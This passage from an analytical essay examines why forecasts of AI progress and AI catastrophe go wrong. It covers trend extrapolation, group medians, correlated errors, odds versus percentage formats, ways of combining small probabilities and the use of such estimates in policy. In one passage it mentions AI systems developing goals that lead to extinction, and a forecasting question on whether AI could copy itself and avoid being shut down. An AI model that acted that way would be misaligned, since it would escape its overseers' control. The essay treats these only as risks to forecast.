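Todd's other explanation is that AI progress sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last. Many of his forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were too low.

Forecasting halfway between two outcomes is a good policy when they are equally likely. Suppose a benchmark score will rise by 20 points next year if the fast trend continues and by 10 if the old trend returns. A forecast of 15 has a squared error of 25 in both cases. A forecast of 20 has a squared error of 0 in one case and 100 in the other, or 50 on average. The forecast of 15 is therefore better on average, even though it is certain to be wrong. If the same change of pace affects every benchmark, forecasts made this way will all be wrong in the same direction.

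In other cases, forecasters would have done better to expect a slowdown. Kahn and Wiener expected far too much by 2000 because they assumed recent progress would continue. In the cost data, long-run progress was also slightly slower than recent trends implied. A forecaster who had learned from these records would have been right to doubt that AI would repeat a single fast year.

Such doubts should shrink as evidence arrives. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the fast trend will last, and each further fast year is twice as likely if the trend is lasting as if it is temporary. The probability that it is lasting rises to 67% after one more fast year, 80% after two and 89% after three. Todd says he had corrected his forecasts by the end of 2025. LEAP's experts seem to have adjusted less. By April 2026 METR's time horizon had been doubling every four or five months for over a year, but the experts'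 median still implied the long-run doubling time of about seven months. The International Energy Agency's solar scenarios are a clearer failure to update, because they showed growth levelling off in edition after edition.

Nardo credits the people who forecast AI capabilities well with "taking log-linear graphs seriously even if they sound sci-fi". That is good advice for a trend with a long and steady record, but it doesn't help forecasters choose which trend to follow when the growth rate changes. Extrapolating the trend also failed for solar power's share of world energy, which Farmer and Lafond projected would reach 20% by 2027.

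### What a group median leaves out

Published forecasts are usually group medians, which don't show how far the minority disagrees. If 70 forecasters expect revenue to double and 30 expect it to grow tenfold, the median is a doubling. It would still be a doubling if the 30 expected hundredfold growth. Someone who reads only the median can't tell that nearly a third of the group expected much more growth.

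A group's median forecast can be too moderate even if every member is calibrated. Suppose everyone knows that progress will differ from its trend by some amount, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Each forecaster sees that amount plus an independent error, also with mean 0 and variance 1. Since half the variation in what they see is error, each forecaster's best prediction is half of what they see. Across a large group the errors cancel, so the median prediction is half the true amount. Outcomes will therefore depart from the trend twice as far as the group predicts, although no forecaster could have done better with the information they had.

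This effect requires forecasters to have different information. It could matter for a hydrogen plant, where one forecaster knows about the permits and another about the electricity supply. It is probably weaker for AI benchmarks, because most forecasters see the same published scores.

There also wasn't always a minority with the right answer. Nearly a quarter of LEAP's experts expected a FrontierMath score of 90% or more by the end of 2030, but many of them presumably didn't expect it by 2026. On the Millennium Prize problems, a quarter of the experts thought success by 2040 very likely, which the median didn't reflect, but that forecast doesn't show how many expected success by 2026.

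Ignoring the minority who make extreme forecasts, as a median does, usually improves accuracy. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, and some people with extreme forecasts are wrong. Medians are a problem mainly when readers treat them as the whole range of opinion.

### Ten misses or one surprise

AI benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, because a better training method or a larger model can improve performance in mathematics, programming and science at once. If forecasters underestimate scores on ten benchmarks in one year, all ten errors may come from a single mistake about the pace of AI.

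We can estimate how much this matters. Suppose that n forecast errors are equally variable and that any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of the errors is then as uncertain as an average of this many independent errors:

effective sample = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

| Correlation between errors | Effective sample from 10 questions | Effective sample from 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
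| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of 0.5, asking ten times as many questions barely increases the effective sample size, which can never exceed 2.

Dependence also makes a run of misses in one direction much less surprising. If ten medians are well calibrated and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten outcomes land above them is 1 in 1,024. The chance rises to 1 in 11 if each error is the sum of a shared part and a separate part, all independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance, which makes the correlation between errors 0.5. All ten outcomes then land above their medians only if the shared part is larger than each of the ten separate parts with its sign reversed. These 11 numbers are independent and have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest.

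Nobody has measured how strongly forecast errors on AI questions are correlated, but the correlation isn't perfect, because some benchmark forecasts in the AI Digest survey were too high and others too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that AI capabilities have surprised experts for over a decade, citing benchmark contests and a 2022 survey of researchers. Several of these surprises came from the same improvement in language models, so together they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent surprises would be.

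Dependence affects large datasets too. The 13,300 forecasts from executives all concern the same ten years of one stock market. Even if we count only ten outcomes, though, well-calibrated 80% intervals would contain four or fewer of them less than 1% of the time, so this is still evidence of overprecision. In Le's market data, allowing for dependence between trades on the same event made the standard errors about 50 times larger. The 353 million trades therefore give estimates about as precise as 140,000 independent trades would.

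Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, concluded that consistent forecasters should always expect to be calibrated if they learn each outcome before making the next forecast. Without that feedback, they should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose someone forecasts a 50% chance that a target will be met on each of ten benchmarks, and thinks that one new training method will decide all ten. Either none or all of the targets will be met, so this person knows in advance that the forecasts will look badly calibrated.

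The distinction gives us a fairer test of AI forecasters. Ten misses in one year could be bad luck. Repeated misses over several years would be harder to excuse, because forecasters see each year's results before they make the next year's forecasts. Alexander thinks this has happened, but some of the graded benchmark forecasts for 2023 and 2025 had no such bias.

Weather researchers deal with the same problem by treating each storm as a unit. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions* (2026) tested 90% intervals for the strength of tropical cyclones on whole storms that the researchers had not used to set the intervals. About 92% of wind speeds fell inside the intervals. Coverage was below 90% for storms that strengthened rapidly, but the forecaster's dilemma implies that some shortfall is normal in a group selected by its outcomes. Doing the same for AI would mean counting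 all the results that depend on one advance as a single case, which would leave very few cases.

Dependence can also make the original forecast wrong. The reactor engineers of 1975 looked for shared causes of failure but missed some important ones. Forecasters who treat AI advances as independent will make a similar error. For ten advances that each have a 10% chance, the chance of all ten is one in ten billion if they are independent, but 10% if one breakthrough would bring them all.

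### Technologies that must be built and sold

The explanations so far don't account for the forecasts of hydrogen and carbon capture, which were much too optimistic. Exponential-growth bias would have made them too low. Overprecision and uncertain growth rates could explain the size of the errors but not their direction.

The best explanation is that forecasters made the opposite of Todd's mistake. A technology with a short record has no older, slower trend to extrapolate, so forecasters may rely on announced plans and a few years of early growth. The companies that announce projects are usually the ones that expect to succeed, and their schedules often assume that nothing will go wrong.

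Suppose that existing plants capture 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and that a new plant is due to raise the total to 0.32 million. To open on time, the new plant needs a permit, finance, construction on schedule and a customer. Each has an independent 80% chance, so the chance of all four is 41%. The correct median is therefore 0.01 million tonnes, even though each step on its own will probably go well. A forecaster who assumes the most likely result at each step will predict 0.32 million tonnes, which is 32 times the correct median.

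Nuclear power has the same weakness, since a plant produces nothing until the whole project is finished. Solar power is an important exception. Forecasters underestimated it even though companies have to build and sell it on a huge scale. A solar farm consists of small identical panels, so a delay at one site doesn't stop the others, and by the 2010s the industry had decades of falling costs behind it. Forecasters are most likely to overestimate large, unfamiliar projects in which several things have to go right before anything works.

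AI benchmarks are at the other extreme, because a company that has trained a better model can post a higher score within days, without finding a customer or changing how anyone works. Putting the model to use in a hospital or a factory takes many more steps, each of which can cause a delay. The same forecaster could therefore underestimate AI's progress on benchmarks while overestimating its progress in the workplace.

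## Asking for probabilities of transformative or catastrophic AI

Estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. Alongside the 2022 tournament, the organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample answered in odds instead of percentages. They first read a list of known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then filled in the X in "1 in X". Their median estimates were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the estimates given as percentages.

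### Format and examples

The follow-up changed the answer format and added examples at the same time, so we can't tell which change lowered the estimates. Some evidence suggests the examples mattered. The economist Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that when his team later removed the rarest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list.

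Percentages may distort answers in the other direction. Most percentages people see in daily life, such as chances of rain, are well above 1%, so people can say 2% when they mean "very unlikely". Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

The odds format alone might even make risks look larger. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think 1 in 700 is the bigger risk because 700 is the bigger number. That research is about people reading probabilities, so it may not apply to people who have to produce them.

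Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the host for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she reasoned that fatal stings were probably more common and raised her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is about 1 in 50,000. However, nobody can reason in the same way from lightning deaths to the probability of transformative or catastrophic AI.

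When Karger gave the interview, nobody had tried the odds format on the tournament's superforecasters or experts. Both groups are more used to probabilities than the public, so the effect on them is probably smaller, but it could still be large. If the odds format lowered the AI experts' estimates by half as many orders of magnitude as it lowered the public's, the experts' median for extinction caused by AI would fall from 3% to about 1 in 26,000.

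Karger also described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that compares ways of asking about low probabilities. Results from the first few hundred people suggested that some methods produce more accurate answers than others, though Karger wasn't sure the difference would hold up.

### A forecast of a vote

The wording of a question can also leave it unclear what a percentage measures. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert on its LEAP panel gave a 23% chance to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the institute had asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose the rapid scenario, rather than the slow or moderate one, as the best match for the state of AI in December 2030, so the 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress are forecasts of vote shares. The institute corrected its report after two readers pointed this out.

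The difference matters because a vote share depends on what other people will think. Suppose a panelist sees a 20% chance of rapid progress. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The institute scores squared errors, so her best answer is the share she expects on average, which is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. If it scored absolute errors, her best answer would be 10%. Another panelist might also answer 24% because he is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that about a quarter of the panel will call it rapid.

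The institute asked in this way because it can count votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. Also, a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still honestly forecast what the others will say. But at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted to answering the simpler question by mistake, and others probably did too.

Another problem is that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. A panelist who expects less than that still has to pick "slow" as the closest match, so the 28% doesn't show how many people expect the slow scenario's capabilities to arrive.

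### Combining very small probabilities

Researchers have to combine the answers they collect, and for small probabilities the choice of method can matter more than any single answer. If five people give the chance of a catastrophe as 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%, the mean is 9.3% and the median is 1%. Some researchers prefer the geometric mean of odds, which here gives about 1.7%. To calculate it, they convert each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiply the five odds, take the fifth root, and convert the result back to a probability.

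| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 40% | 9.3% | 1% | 1.7% |
| The same, with 0.1% changed to 1 in 30 million | 9.3% | 1% | 0.2% |
| The same, with 40% changed to 90% | 19.3% | 1% | 2.9% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest answer, since the 40% answer contributes 8 of the 9.3 percentage points. The geometric mean is sensitive to very low answers, and the median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. If a decision-maker thinks each of the five people is equally likely to have the right view, the mean is correct. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five are estimating the same number and are as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high. We can't tell from the answers alone which of these assumptions is closer to the truth.

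A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, between 3% and 6% of the answers to four of the tournament's extinction questions were exactly zero, and superforecasters gave at least two-thirds of those zeros. The analysis left the zeros out of its averages, which is reasonable but raises the results by excluding the least worried forecasters.

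The size of a disagreement depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. The tournament's AI experts gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and superforecasters gave 2%. That gap is ten percentage points, compared with less than three for extinction caused by AI. But the ratio is larger for extinction, at about eight to one compared with six to one. Karger points out that the ratio matters more when someone multiplies a probability by the harm a disaster would cause, while the difference in percentage points matters more when someone wants to keep a risk below some level, such as 5%.

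The choice also affects how much the two groups seem to have converged. Before any discussion, the AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the gap had fallen from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

### Why accuracy prizes barely help

Prizes for accuracy give forecasters little reason to think hard about small probabilities. Under the Brier score, reporting r when the true probability is p worsens the expected score by (p − r)². If the true probability is 1%, reporting 0.1% worsens it by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. If a tournament pays $1,000 for a perfect score on a question and deducts $1,000 times the Brier score, a forecaster who reports 0.1% will win, on average, only about 8 cents less than one who reports 1%.

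Reporting 40% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.01 to the expected penalty under the Brier score, over 120 times as much as reporting 0.1% when the true probability is 1%. Under the log score, the first mistake adds only about one and a half times as much as the second (0.020 compared with 0.014). The log score is therefore better for rare events, but its penalty has no upper limit, which makes it awkward to use for paying prizes. Probabilities that are too low also still score best whenever none of the events happens, as with the no-change rule in the 2022 tournament.

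No scoring rule can reward a correct forecast of extinction, but researchers can test different ways of asking for one. Karger suggests trying several question formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges, and then using whichever format gives the most accurate answers for questions whose answers nobody can check. This would show whether a format helps people express small probabilities, but not whether they understand AI.

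### Splitting a risk into stages

A forecaster can avoid naming one tiny probability by splitting the event into stages, each with a probability of ordinary size. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for AI that could do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour. They named ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had been met:

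| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
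| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that any framework with ten such factors is "almost fated to produce low odds". They had entered a contest whose judges gave probabilities between about 10% and 45%.

The main objection to such calculations is that stages tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI research is in a fast period, when each of ten stages has a 90% chance of success, and a 70% chance that it is in a slow period, when each has a 44% chance. The overall chance of success at each stage is then about 58%. Multiplying the ten 58% chances gives 0.4%, the same as the result above. But the chance that all ten stages succeed is about 10%, nearly all of it from the fast period. A forecaster who knows that nine stages have succeeded can be almost certain that the period is fast, and should give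 the tenth about a 90% chance.

Multiplying the factors is still correct if each one assumes that all the earlier stages have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that theirs do. For example, they assumed that a world on track for such AI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's. They also thought that powerful AI would make war and strict regulation more likely. Success at earlier stages can therefore raise some later probabilities and lower others. But it is hard to imagine nine successes vividly enough to estimate the probability of the tenth, and small errors can change the product a lot. If every factor were a tenth higher, the product would be 1.0%, more than twice as high.

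Listing many routes to disaster can also inflate the estimated risk. If someone names ten separate ways in which AI could cause a disaster and gives each a 2% chance, the chance of at least one is about 18% if they are independent. The estimate can therefore depend on how finely the analyst divides the problem, because adding stages that must all occur lowers it and adding routes raises it.

Conditional forecasts are hard to check because nobody can score them if the condition is never met. AI models now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges.

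The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI had matched a top team of virologists on a test about solving problems with laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to do this only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

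At first sight, the experts should therefore have raised their estimate fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, once the capability arrived. A person who puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the capability exists can consistently give the capability at most a 20% chance of existing in time, because a higher chance would push the overall risk above 0.3%.

In a later experiment, forecasters overpredicted the effect of AI. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use the internet, and others could also use AI models from mid-2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports predictions of the results from 77 forecasters. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. The actual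 rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, so there was no sign that AI had helped.

If the groups were of similar size, only about nine people succeeded in total, too few to rule out a modest benefit. But a 27% success rate would have meant about 20 successes in the AI group alone. Virologists made the largest errors, with a median forecast of 40% for the AI group, compared with 16% among superforecasters.

Among the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the results, the median chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, their median rose only to 0.7%. Forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on a test and overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory. We saw the same two errors with benchmarks and workplaces.

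### A probability without a size

Even an accurate probability of disaster doesn't tell us how bad the disaster would be. The statistician and former trader Nassim Taleb describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but bets on a fall. This can make sense. If the market has a 70% chance of rising by 1% and a 30% chance of falling by 10%, the average change is a fall of 2.3%.

Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, shows how much this matters for heavy-tailed losses. Suppose that, beyond a high threshold K, the chance of a loss greater than x falls in proportion to x^−α. The average loss among those above the threshold is then

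K × α / (α − 1)

if α is greater than 1. When α is 3, the average is only 1.5 times the threshold. When α is 1.15, a value that Taleb uses as an illustration, it is 7.7 times the threshold. If α is 1 or less, as in the fit to nuclear accident costs, the average is infinite.

Someone can therefore overestimate the probability of a disaster while underestimating the expected loss. Suppose that losses above $1 billion have a 1% chance and that α is 1.15. A person who says 2% doubles the probability, but if she assumes the loss would be $1 billion, she calculates an expected loss of $20 million, when the correct figure is $77 million. Taleb argues that psychologists who found that people overestimate rare events have often confused probability with expected loss. Overpriced longshots in prediction markets likewise don't show that traders overestimate expected losses.

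In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo extend the criticism to forecasting tournaments. They argue that asking whether a loss will pass a threshold is nearly useless for managing risk, and that researchers should instead use extreme value theory, which estimates the shape of a tail from the largest events on record. For pandemics, they estimate a tail exponent (α) below 1, which implies a distribution with no finite mean.

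Philip Tetlock, Yunzi Lu and Barbara Mellers replied that tournaments were meant to help analysts make better judgements on questions that resolve quickly, not to estimate the tails of distributions, and that the two approaches complement each other. They also argued that anyone who calls for costly precautions against a rare disaster relies on an unstated judgement of its probability. But they accepted that it was unclear how far their methods could improve forecasts of such events.

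The reply is strongest where there are no past events to analyse. Extreme value theory can use data from centuries of pandemics, but there has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate a tail, so someone has to judge the probability. Taleb's criticism also has less force for extinction, because the number of deaths is fixed by definition. It matters more for "catastrophe", which in a survey might mean 100,000 deaths or a tenth of humanity. Asking about catastrophes of several sizes partly solves this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) does this by having AI models forecast a range of risks each week, at different severities and over different periods.

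### Whether policy should use these numbers

Public use of such estimates has grown. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10%. Harford suggests that people who give such figures are making them up.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for this view in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a government should act on a probability only if the forecaster can justify it to people who don't already agree. An insurer can cite thousands of similar cases, and an astronomer estimating asteroid risk can cite the laws of physics. People who forecast human extinction from AI have neither, so Narayanan and Kapoor consider the numbers personal opinions that look more precise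 than they are. They add that a good record on ordinary questions can't show that a forecaster is accurate about rare events.

Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, takes the risk seriously but partly agrees with this. She compares science to a court, which excludes some useful evidence because strict rules prevent worse mistakes. She thinks that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, vaccine bans would be more likely to follow than thoughtful AI regulation. But strict standards also delay agreement. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide would cause, and by her estimate a scientific consensus took about eighty years to form.

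Cotra thinks that a delay of this kind could be fatal with AI, because the technology changes faster than researchers can study it. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which AI tools seemed to slow programmers down. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, people dropped out or changed what they worked on, because they didn't want to risk having to do their usual tasks without AI. Cotra proposes gathering evidence faster. She doesn't argue that governments should act on anyone's probability of extinction, so she disagrees with the two critics more about the danger of waiting than about method.

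An unreliable probability can be good enough for some decisions but not for others. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of discussion. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. At the end, the median estimate was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

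Suppose that such a catastrophe would cost at least $100 trillion, roughly one year of the world's output, and that a safety measure would cut its probability by a tenth. If the measure costs $10 billion, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%, so both groups should support it. If it costs $1 trillion, the probability has to exceed 10%, so only the worried group should support it. The objection that the numbers are unreliable is therefore much stronger against expensive policies than against cheap ones. Some of the sceptics made a similar point, with one writing that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

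### Whether past misses justify higher estimates

Since forecasters have often underestimated AI, it is tempting to conclude that they also underestimate the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. But most of the known errors concern when AI would acquire some ability. The chance of catastrophe also depends on what happens once AI has it:

chance of catastrophe = chance that powerful AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

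This leaves out catastrophes caused by weaker AI. The table shows a forecaster who gives a 2% chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives, then learns that AI has progressed much faster than she forecast.

| Period | Chance of powerful AI | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035, before the correction | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| By 2035, after it | 50% | 2% | 1.0% |
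| By 2100, before the correction | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| By 2100, after it | 99% | 2% | 2.0% |

The correction makes the risk by 2035 five times as high but hardly changes the risk by 2100, because she already expected powerful AI by then. Past timing errors are therefore a good reason to raise short-range estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts give a 0.3% chance that AI will be involved in a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. If AI develops twice as fast as they expect, and the risk rises equally fast, their estimate should reach 2% by about 2038.

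In the 2023 discussion, differences over timing explain little of the longer-range disagreement. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. Dividing each group's median probability of catastrophe by its median probability of such AI gives a rough chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives: 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried group. Raising the sceptics' 90% to 100% would increase their overall estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

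The groups disagreed about whether AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A mathematics benchmark or a solved Millennium Prize problem provides little evidence about any of these. The groups looked for questions resolving by 2030 that might bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The groups expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

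Errors about timing could matter more than the table suggests. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, so the 2% might be too low. If it should be 3%, the risk by 2100 rises to about 3%. But how much to raise it is a judgement about how society copes with faster progress, and doesn't follow from past forecasting errors.

The sceptics may also have expected the effects of powerful AI to arrive too slowly. They didn't expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the worried group expected this by 2045. The two groups gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, to a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over that period, a little over 2 percentage points would fall before 2100. If events moved five times as fast, more than 11 would. So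 a sceptic who accepts that AI is progressing faster than expected should consider whether the same is true of its effects. The evidence on those effects is mixed. Forecasters underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow, but overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory.

The 2022 tournament also suggests that forecasters don't fully separate when advanced AI will arrive from how much harm it will do. Its superforecasters expected advanced AI in about 2060, yet their probability of extinction more than quadrupled when they were asked to assume that AGI or transformative AI would arrive by 2070. If a forecaster's probabilities are consistent and they think an event is at least 50% likely, assuming that it happens can at most double their probability of anything else. The definitions differed between the questions and group medians needn't be consistent, but some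 participants had probably not connected their two forecasts.

A more general reason to raise very small estimates is that the reasoning behind them may be wrong, as with the Space Shuttle. A sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12%, but thinks there is a 5% chance that her whole view of AI is mistaken and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, should raise her estimate to about 0.6%. This applies even if forecasters haven't underestimated AI.

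### Rules for survey designers

Survey designers can't make these probabilities reliable, but they can make it much easier to see what the answers mean. The evidence supports several rules:

- Randomly assign people to percentages or odds, with or without examples. The four groups would separate the two changes that the public survey made together. If the answers differ by a factor of a thousand, publish that fact as prominently as the median.
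- Choose examples across the whole range, from 1 in 5 to 1 in 10 million. A logarithmic scale gives small probabilities enough room. *The Improbability Scale* proposes minus the base-10 logarithm of the probability, which turns 2% into 1.7 and 1 in 30 million into 7.5.
- Add a few rare events with known frequencies, in the same format. If someone is wrong by a factor of a thousand about deaths from lightning, readers should know that before they rely on the same person's estimate for AI.
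- Ask directly for the belief that matters, even if nobody can score it. A forecast of how a panel will vote can go alongside it as a separate question.
- State the date and the number of deaths, and ask about several of each.
- Ask separately for the chance that a capability arrives, the chance of harm if it does and the chance of harm if it doesn't. Then ask for the overall chance, show people any inconsistency and let them revise whichever answer they trust least.
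- Publish every individual answer, including the zeros, and choose the method of combining them before seeing the results.
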